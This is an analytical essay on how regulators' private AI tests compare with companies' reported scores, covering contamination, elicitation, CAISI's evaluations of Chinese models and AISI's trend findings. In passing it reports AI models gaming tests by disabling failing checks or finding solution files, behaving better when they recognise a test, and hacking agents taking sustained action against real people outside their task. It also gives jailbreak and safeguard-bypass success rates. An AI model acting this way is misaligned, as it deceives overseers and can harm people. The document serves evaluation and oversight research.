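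Suppose a company reports 70% on its own programming test and the regulator's private test gives 50%. The regulator runs the company's test with its own set-up and gets 55%. It then obtains the company's software, runs the private items with it in a closed environment, and gets 65%. Changing the set-up moves the score by 15 points on either test, and changing the items moves it by 5. Most of the gap therefore comes from the regulator's weaker elicitation, and the company has done nothing wrong. On a test of dangerous abilities, the reverse pattern would be suspicious, such as the company reporting 20% and the regulator getting 45%.

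A high score can also come from a loophole in the test environment. The International Network gives examples of models that look up answers online, switch off the checks that their code fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the system. If the company's version of a test has such a loophole and the regulator's doesn't, the scores will differ even though both grading programs work as intended. The best way to find out whether a model used a loophole is to read the full record of what it did.

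Contamination and selection can be hard to tell apart because both make the published score too high. In some cases, the regulator can distinguish them by rerunning the published test. If the company kept the best of many runs, a new run will probably score lower, whereas a model that has memorised the answers will do well again. If the company ran ten tests and published only three, rerunning those three won't reveal the omission, so the regulator has to run the other seven as well.

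Rewording the published questions is not enough to test for contamination. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the published wording of school arithmetic problems. The models' accuracy rose by 25 points on those problems, compared with problems that had not leaked, and by 19 points on rewordings they had never seen. An auditor who compared the original wording with the new one would have seen a difference of only about 6 points and missed roughly three quarters of the effect (a rough estimate, with an interval from 50% to 113%). Xiao and Cheng's comparison of original and paraphrased questions has the same weakness, so the small differences they found are weaker evidence that the models were uncontaminated than they first appear. New problems with new answers, like those in GSM1k, avoid this weakness.

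New problems may be slightly harder than the old ones. Opoku and Banahene treat the observed gap as the effect of exposure plus the ordinary difference between two versions of a test. They estimate the ordinary difference with a control bank of items that have never been public and that go through the same rewriting. A regulator could do something similar with two batches of private items written at different times. If a model does 9 points better on the published items than on new ones, and 3 points better on the older private batch than on the newer one, about 6 points can be attributed to exposure. This kind of caution makes contamination harder to detect. Opoku and Banahene's strict rule for claiming contamination detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of simulated audits.

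None of these follow-up tests can show whether a company meant to deceive, because careless and dishonest testing look much the same to an outsider. To prove fraud, a regulator would need internal records or a witness, as in the Volkswagen case.

### When the results agree

If the private test gives about the same result as the company's, several of the causes in the table become unlikely. But the company and the regulator may have made the same mistake. For example, both might test a model's hacking ability with similar software and budgets and find that it fails, even though a patient attacker with better tools could make it succeed.

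*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to conclude from a poor test result that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Failure at the test task must rule out success at the real one. The elicitation must also have been strong enough. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could perhaps justify this last assumption for human misuse, for instance by working with a version of the model that has no safety training, which ordinary users can't get. They see no way to justify it at present for a model that acts on its own. They want regulators to stop development if a company cannot justify its assumptions, a much tougher rule than requiring two matching scores.

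Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Beyond Benchmarks* that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future. Physics tells us that a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will also withstand one at 30, but no comparable theory connects an AI model's answer to one request with its answer to the next. They imagine a test for a talking toy in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing any request with that word, and still give a child instructions for a bomb if the child asked without using it.

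This objection is overstated for requests that resemble the test items. If the regulator draws its items at random from real use, the sampling argument for secret tests applies however the model produces its answers. The objection is much stronger for use that differs from the test, such as a new kind of attack or a language the test left out. The test can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly drawn items, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

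A model may also recognise from an artificial scenario that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the items. It may then behave better than in ordinary use, so the company's test and the regulator's could agree on a result that is too good. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning about being tested. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo, which tests models for AI companies, therefore argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

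## What have governments' private tests found?

The most detailed public results from governments' private tests come from CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI doesn't need the developers' cooperation. CAISI gives the same tests to leading American models, which can serve as the reference models needed to compare public and private scores.

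### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, the larger of two new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) reported results on nine benchmarks in five areas. Seven were public, and two were held out.

One of the held-out tests was PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. In each task, the model gets a command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new program passes. The other held-out test was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

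The table gives scores in percent. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model, and the two GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Benchmark | Area | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | – | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 32 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
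| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 92 | 99 |
| Overall ability, in points | | 800 | 999 | 749 | 1260 |

V4 scored an estimated 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, based on part of the test. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems.

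CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI read DeepSeek's own published scores as placing V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the company's technical report, put the model about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. CAISI's estimate differs from that statement by two to five months, rather than the six months implied by its reading of the scores.

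V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the public test that OpenAI had abandoned in February, and 16 points behind on PortBench, but the published figures are too imprecise to show that the gap really differs between the two software tests. V4's standard errors, which CAISI published in July, are 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 on PortBench. If those for Opus 4.6 are about the same as for the later Opus 4.8 (1.5 and 4.0), the 11-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of 7.4 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

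### How CAISI turns scores into months

To combine nine scores into one number, CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. In CAISI's version the AI models are the students, and the probability that model i solves item j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The chance is 73% if ability is higher by 1 and 27% if it is lower by 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones that V4 didn't take. It gives each of the five areas equal weight.

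Unlike a plain average, this method gives a model more credit for succeeding on hard items, and it can compare two models even if they were given somewhat different tests. CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about three times as high. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI also plots ability against release date, which shows how much earlier American models reached V4's level.

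The formula has only one ability number for each model, so it implies that Opus 4.6 should have the same advantage in odds over V4 on every item. But V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. The formula also has no term for contamination. If a model had memorised the answers to a public benchmark, its estimated ability would go up just as if it had become more capable.

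Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models, object that PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond account for V4's large deficit. This is plausible because these three tests make up half the total weight if the weights are spread over the nine listed tests alone. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each get a fifth because each is the only test in its area, and PortBench gets a tenth.

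Brand and Lambert point to an index by the research group Epoch AI, which also uses item response theory but combines other benchmarks. On that index, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates that America leads by about seven months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore higher than these, but not by much. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) makes the more basic criticism that any single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched and which they haven't. V4, for example, is level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics but well behind it in hacking.

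### GLM-5.2 as a worked example

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed three weeks later. Unlike the V4 report, it gave standard errors for each score, so anyone can do the calculation that the V4 figures didn't allow.

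| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |

GLM-5.2 is 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 36.3 points behind on PortBench. The standard errors of these two gaps are

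√(2.0² + 1.8²) = 2.7 points

√(4.5² + 2.6²) = 5.2 points

The gaps differ by 30.6 points, with a standard error of √(2.7² + 5.2²), or 5.9 points. The difference is about 5.2 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from about 19 to 42 points. The calculation leaves out the correlation between the two models' results, which CAISI didn't publish. Including it would probably make the difference even clearer.

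GLM-5.2 looks much closer to GPT-5.5 on the public software test than on the private one, and luck is not a serious explanation for the difference. We would expect this pattern if Z.ai had trained on SWE-bench Verified or something very like it.

### Why this does not prove contamination

The same calculation gives nearly the same result for two American models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is 6.1 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3 points behind it on PortBench, a swing of 23.4 points, or about 4.4 standard errors. Treating GLM-5.2's result as proof of contamination would therefore mean drawing much the same conclusion about Opus 4.8. Similarly, GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41% on the two software tests, almost the same as V4's 74% and 44%.

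The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference model. If the reference is Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 is 11.8 points behind on the public test and 19.0 behind on the private one. The gap is 7.2 points wider on the private test, but that is only 1.1 standard errors, so the apparent evidence against Z.ai disappears. GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at porting software, or GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 may both have got more help from SWE-bench Verified than GPT-5.5 did, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

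Some of the tests with large gaps are public, so secrecy isn't what they have in common, either. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, GLM-5.2 is 31.2 points behind GPT-5.5, nearly as far as on PortBench. In December 2025, before PortBench appeared in its reports, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi was 6.8 points behind GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified but 33.5 points behind on Cybench, a public hacking test. Chinese models may simply be weaker at long tasks that require them to use tools and recover from their own mistakes.

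The models' fairly high scores on SWE-bench Verified are an innocent explanation for the small gap between them there, but not an adequate one. High scores can squeeze a real difference in ability into a few points. Converting the scores to odds should largely undo this, yet GPT-5.5's odds are still only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 5 times on PortBench. (The conversion is rough, since PortBench gives partial credit.) The faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified might explain part of the difference, because a genuine improvement in ability doesn't help on a task whose checks reject correct answers.

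The tasks also differ, since a model has to repair an existing project in SWE-bench Verified, often with a small change, but write a whole program in PortBench. CAISI allows twice the computing budget on PortBench. A better comparison would use a private set of repair tasks that match the public ones, like the set GSM1k provided for school arithmetic.

PortBench is still informative about Z.ai's claim, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on it than Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had named. But the private test wasn't really needed to cast doubt on the claim, since GLM-5.2 was also well behind Opus 4.8 when CAISI ran both on SWE-bench Verified.

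### The objection that nobody can check

CAISI's first large evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, a mix of public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

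In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the report advocacy and attacks its "secret benchmarks", which outsiders can neither reproduce nor verify. Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals and is hardly neutral, but the point about reproduction is correct. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, audit its tasks for faults as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, or check whether the tasks happen to suit American models.

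In May 2026, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but NIST's list of the centre's publications, which runs to December, doesn't include one. A description of how CAISI chose the tools, how many tasks there are and how people perform on them would answer many of Hartford's questions without revealing any of the tasks.

For now, outsiders have to rely on indirect checks. They can rerun the public tests in the suite, and CAISI publishes the agent software and token budgets it used. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) They can also compare CAISI's results with another government's. In hacking, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, and AISI in Britain reached the same conclusion from its own set of narrow hacking tasks. This agreement supports CAISI's overall picture but doesn't confirm the PortBench results, because PortBench tests something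 else.

### An American judge of American companies' rivals

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its published evaluations concern the competitors of American companies. When the 2025 report came out, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said it made clear that "American AI dominates". Hartford concludes that the report is industrial policy, and also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, whose results might have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models. This complaint is partly unfair, because one of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but one open model is not much of a basis for comparison.

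Some of CAISI's published findings favor Chinese models, which suggests that it isn't simply trying to make them look bad. It found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where it compared costs. On a private test of whether attackers can hijack a model while it works through someone's email and documents, none of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Kimi K2 Thinking scored highest of the seven models on one of the mathematics tests. CAISI also reported that GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, solved some Cybench tasks by finding the answers online, and that none of the DeepSeek models it checked did this.

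The choice of which models to evaluate could still introduce a subtler bias. The Action Plan asks for published evaluations of Chinese models, and these include American models mostly for comparison. Even if every score is accurate, a reader will learn far more about weaknesses in models from DeepSeek and Z.ai than in those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI's presentation of V4 has a related problem. One chart compares V4 with the best American models on two groups of benchmarks. V4 looks level with them on the first group, which DeepSeek reported. The second group comes from CAISI's own suite, and the caption describes it as benchmarks on which V4 lags. V4 would be expected to look worse on tests picked for that reason. CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This is a good defense of the eight-month estimate, which uses all nine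 tests, but not of the chart. The full table, which shows V4 ahead of Opus 4.6 on four tests, is a much fairer summary.

The suite also changes between reports. By July, it no longer included ARC-AGI-2 and had added ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. There may be good reasons for both changes, but a published preregistration would let outsiders confirm that the results did not influence them.

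### Different set-ups and unequal secrecy

CAISI tested every model on software tasks with the same simple agent, a program that lets the model use tools step by step within a fixed budget. Brand and Lambert think this understates the abilities of models trained to work inside more elaborate coding tools. To show what better tools allow, they cite the conversion of Bun, a large piece of software, to another programming language, which changed a million lines of code. Brand, who wrote most of their comment, thinks the open models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

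A simple agent would distort the comparison only if it held some models back more than others, and there is some sign that it did. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, a summary on the site where DeepSeek publishes its models. CAISI measured 74% and 79%, which is about 7 points lower for V4 and 2 points lower for Opus 4.6. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's and attributes this to its prompts, agent software and budgets. If its set-up lowered V4's PortBench score by the same extra 5 points, that would account for nearly a third of the 16-point gap there.

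To rule out mistakes in running the Chinese models, CAISI first reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, and for GLM-5.2 on a mathematics exam as well. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. A matching score on GPQA-Diamond shows that the model is running properly, but it doesn't show that the agent is getting the best out of the model on a long programming task.

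The models also ran in different places. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it controlled, so Z.ai and DeepSeek never received the PortBench tasks. It sent the text of each task to the American models through cloud services, so OpenAI and Anthropic, or the firms that host their models, could in principle have kept it.

If an American company had trained on tasks it received this way, its next model should have done suspiciously well on PortBench. Anthropic's score rose only from 60% for Opus 4.6 in the May report to 60.7% for Opus 4.8 in July, while the two models' SWE-bench Verified scores were 79% and 87%. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's conduct until it finished training Opus 4.8. There is no similar pair of scores for OpenAI's largest models. The arrangement also gets riskier each time CAISI reuses the same tasks.

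### What the tests have found about safeguards

CAISI's and AISI's safeguard tests have often provided results missing from the company's own report. For example, Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability, so CAISI had no company results to contradict.

CAISI has a private set of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, which involve building an attack step by step but include no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. A company that had run only the first test might well have concluded that the safeguard worked. On a private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than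 American ones.

The comparison with American models is deliberately uneven. CAISI tested those models with the filters that their makers run on their own servers, because that is how the public uses them. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who had downloaded it would use it. This comparison is useful for judging what a malicious user can get, but less useful for judging how carefully each company trained its model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can also remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

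The two governments' institutes have also tested a model together. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, covers tests on a small set of public and private benchmarks. One was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-guarded company.

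Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment includes no response from Moonshot. The assessment's timing matters because a company can strengthen a model's refusals before it publishes the weights but can't recall copies that people download afterwards.

The same joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's own report had given it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is harmless, but it suggests that even a government institute's published margin of error can be too narrow to cover a change in test set-up.

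GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues also ran their own simulated tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what CAISI had found for GLM-5.2.

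American companies have mostly dealt with the institutes privately, before release, and developers fixed problems that came up in the early joint work. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also keep repairing safeguards after launch, which Z.ai and Moonshot can't do for copies that other people have downloaded.

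## What does a regulator learn by building its own tests?

*Certified Safe* presents private tests as a way to achieve regulatory learning, in which a regulator gains knowledge that lets it improve its rules, but the paper doesn't describe the steps. A regulator would have to turn a feared harm into a task it can score and find out how much the score depends on elicitation. It would then have to run the task on one model after another, compare the results with its forecasts, and revise its requirements or guidance.

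If building its own tests works, the regulator gets knowledge of what models can do, a record of each company's reliability, staff who can question a company's evidence, and better rules. It may well get some of these without the others. AISI is the best test case because it tested more than 30 models in its first two years. It has done well at learning about the technology but much less well at improving rules, which it has no power to make.

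### Turning a feared harm into a task

The AI Security Institute (AISI) starts with risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model's ability could lead to real-world harm. In its account of its first year, AISI argues that without this work nobody can translate a test result into a level of risk.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a test prompted by the fear that a model could help someone without scientific training produce a dangerous virus. Such a person would need a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), which non-experts generally find hard to write. So AISI asks models to write protocols and grades them from 1 to 10, where a grade below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

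AISI then checked the grades by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory. It also ran a study with non-experts, some of whom used AI models while others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have.

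The laboratory check makes a high grade more credible, but it doesn't show that a model with a low grade is harmless. AISI learned to be careful about this in its hacking tests, where a model's performance varied greatly between areas. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence of how much the model could help an attacker in others.

### Learning how much elicitation matters

AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools, and raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version of the software needed only about 13% as many tokens as the unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate, so the same attack would cost roughly an eighth as much. AISI measured these gains on the tasks it used to develop the software, so they may be smaller on new ones.

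A regulator needs numbers like these before it can set a threshold. Suppose a rule restricts any model that solves at least 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and a company reports 25%. If two weeks of work can raise a model's score by 10 points, the company's result is not reassuring. AISI admits that its own results may also be too low, because it often can't retrain the models it tests and doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use.

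### Running the tests on successive models

The trends report gives these results, mostly for the best model at each date:

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved (summer 2025) |
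| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the experts' score (2022) | About 60% above it (2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat a model's safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Running several rounds of tests let AISI estimate that the length of hacking task a model can complete half the time was doubling at least every eight months. A single round would have filled only one column of this table, too little to estimate a trend.

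The last row is the least general because it compares only two models. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and simple, widely known tricks still worked on some recent models. It also found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a regulator can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

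Some results were reassuring. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. It found no written reasoning about underperforming, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently. In another study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who used internet search. Findings like these can help a regulator avoid writing unnecessary rules.

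### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, companies would have a reason to forecast their models' scores accurately, since a forecast that was too high would require costly extra security and one that was too low could halt the training. Over several models, the regulator would learn which companies understand their own technology.

A regulator can check its own understanding the same way. If models could complete one-hour hacking tasks half the time in mid-2025, and that task length doubles every eight months, they should complete four-hour tasks half the time by autumn 2026. AISI says its trends report is not a forecast, but a regulator could write down such a figure and later compare it with test results.

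AISI has since compared some of its expectations with later results. In May 2026 it described how overseeing AI agents and catching them doing something undesirable was likely to get harder. It then tracked the properties that make this oversight possible while it tested new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A regulator that had planned its rules around the May forecast would now know that it had less time than it had expected.

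### Records of firms and staff who ask better questions

Salvador expects a regulator to form views on how reliable each firm is. The regulator's board would use a firm's experience, among other things, to decide how closely to supervise a project. Firms would have a strong reason to protect their reputations, because they would need approval for a new model every year or two.

The regulator risks mistaking familiarity with a company for evidence that it can be trusted. Salvador describes how Boeing, which American regulators had known for decades, persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. A record of how often a company's results held up when replicated or compared with private tests would be a much better basis for trust.

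AISI may have such a record, but the trends report doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. The public can see that safeguards vary a lot between companies, but not which companies have weak ones. CAISI's reports on named Chinese models do let readers compare a company's scores with a government's, though for very few companies.

The claim that building tests makes a regulator's staff better at their jobs is mostly an inference. Someone who has watched two weeks of elicitation raise a score by 10 points will probably ask a company how long it spent on elicitation. Someone who has written a grading guide for an automated grader and compared its grades with an expert's will want to see the answers the company's grader got wrong. AISI's accounts describe plenty of this work but don't measure whether it makes people better at reviewing a company's evidence.

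### From broad principles to specific rules

Salvador recommends that a new regulator begin with broad principles and add specific rules as it gains experience. A principle sets an aim, such as preventing a model from giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, while a rule sets a requirement that anyone can check, such as a maximum score on a particular test. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can leave out important dangers while giving an illusion of safety, and this is most likely when the regulator knows little.

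Private tests could help a regulator move from a principle to a specific requirement. In the biology example, it might start with the principle and spend several years studying what novices can do with different models. It could then require that a model raise a novice's odds of writing a feasible protocol by no more than a stated amount. The company would know this requirement but not the exact protocols in the regulator's test.

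Experience can also mislead regulators. Salvador describes the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators set standards as if no future harm could be much worse than, or very different from, those they have seen. Tests built from past models could encourage this mistake, so the regulator would still need some broad principles to cover dangers it has no test for.

Salvador argues that approval gets easier with practice, citing the fall in the FDA's median review time for new drugs from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. This is only weak support for private tests. The FDA also began collecting fees from drug companies in that period, partly to speed up reviews, so the added funding may explain much of the improvement. Reviews can also get faster without the rules getting better.

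### What changed because of AISI's tests?

The clearest effects have been on companies' safeguards. AISI works with developers to attack their models and to find and fix weaknesses. The large improvement in defences against biological misuse came after several companies added layers of protection and put more effort into finding and repairing flaws. AISI's work probably contributed, but the trends report doesn't separate its effect from that of the companies' own testing.

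AISI has also changed its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in a hacking test had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests live, and reconsidered how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it could resume most of its testing. A regulator that only read companies' reports would not have caused this incident, but it would also have had less reason to learn how to contain such agents.

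The effect on rules is so far mostly planned. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it will draw on three years of testing to help develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. AISI also says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. Its record shows that a government can learn a lot from its own tests, but not yet that this learning produces better regulation.

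### The European Union's routes to learning

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on ways to learn other than having regulators build their own tests. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including codes of practice, reporting duties, tests in real-world conditions, regular reviews of the law and regulatory sandboxes. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on how the law applies, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions copied the idea. The AI Act requires EU member states to set up AI sandboxes.

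The "bathtub" is a diagram from social science. Rules run down one side from the European Commission to the companies that make and use AI, and evidence runs up the other. National authorities, expert panels and the Commission's AI Office sit in between. One company's experience is rarely enough to change a law, so these bodies have to combine evidence from many companies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that the EU lacks the technical means to do this well. They want standardised testing environments so that results from different companies are comparable.

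In a sandbox, a company can tell the regulator that a requirement is unclear or impossible to meet, which it can't do for a private test it has never seen. But a company that wants to hide a weakness is unlikely to reveal it in a sandbox. Companies also worry that taking part in a sandbox may not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

The EU has one clear advantage over Britain in that it can act on evidence more directly. The Commission can adopt more detailed rules under the Act, and its own AI Office oversees general-purpose models, whereas AISI can only advise.

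### Does the regulator need to build the tests, or keep them secret?

A regulator could learn much of this from open tests, incident reports and companies' own data. AISI used outside data to estimate how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The gap was about four months on a collection of well-known benchmarks and up to eight months on longer tasks from the research organisation METR. AISI suggested that the two figures might differ because the trailing developers tune their models more heavily for the well-known benchmarks, or because open models are worse at long tasks. AISI later made a more specific estimate from its own hacking tests, putting GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

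Incident reports cover failures that nobody thought to test for. Salvador wants a central database of harms and near misses, like those that the FAA and FDA keep. But incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Congress didn't require drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug until after a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. A test can give some warning of a harm that hasn't happened yet.

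A company knows its model well and can see how people use it, so a regulator with full access to the company's records could learn more about that one model from them than from its own tests. But the regulator would still rely on the company's choices about what to measure, and it would struggle to compare companies that had measured different things.

| What the regulator wants to know | Does it need to build the test? | Must the items be secret from companies? |
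|---|---|---|
| How much elicitation changes scores | No | No |
| What goes wrong in ordinary use | No | No |
| Whether a rule is clear and workable | No | No |
| What to ask about a company's test | Probably, because staff learn by doing it | No |
| Whether a threat known from secret intelligence is realistic | Usually | Usually, to protect the intelligence |
| Whether models are improving on the same items | No, if another body has a good test | Yes, or the rise may come from contamination |
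| Whether a company's score is inflated | No, if another body has a good test | Yes |

Secrecy therefore matters most for checking companies' results and for reusing test items over several years. Otherwise, a regulator learns mostly by designing tests, running them and reading what the models did. It could do this with a public test, and outside researchers could then help it find mistakes. This makes Salvador's case for building tests stronger than his case for keeping all of them private.

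### How a regulator can lose what it has learned

A regulator learns little from a test once models do very well on it. On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. That leaves only about 17 points for improvement, and some of those may reflect faulty questions. AISI recommends giving partial credit and dividing hard tasks into stages, so that a test can detect progress long before a model completes the whole task. When a test needs replacing, the regulator can keep tracking the trend by giving the old and new tests to the same models for a while.

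When staff leave, a regulator may still have its test items but no longer know why it chose a certain threshold or which answers tend to fool the grader. Salvador suggests a waiting period before a regulator's employees can join an AI company. This would protect other companies' secrets, but the regulator would still lose the employees' expertise. AISI writes down its risk model, methods and scoring before each test, which should help new staff more than a waiting period would, provided they also get the reasons for later changes.

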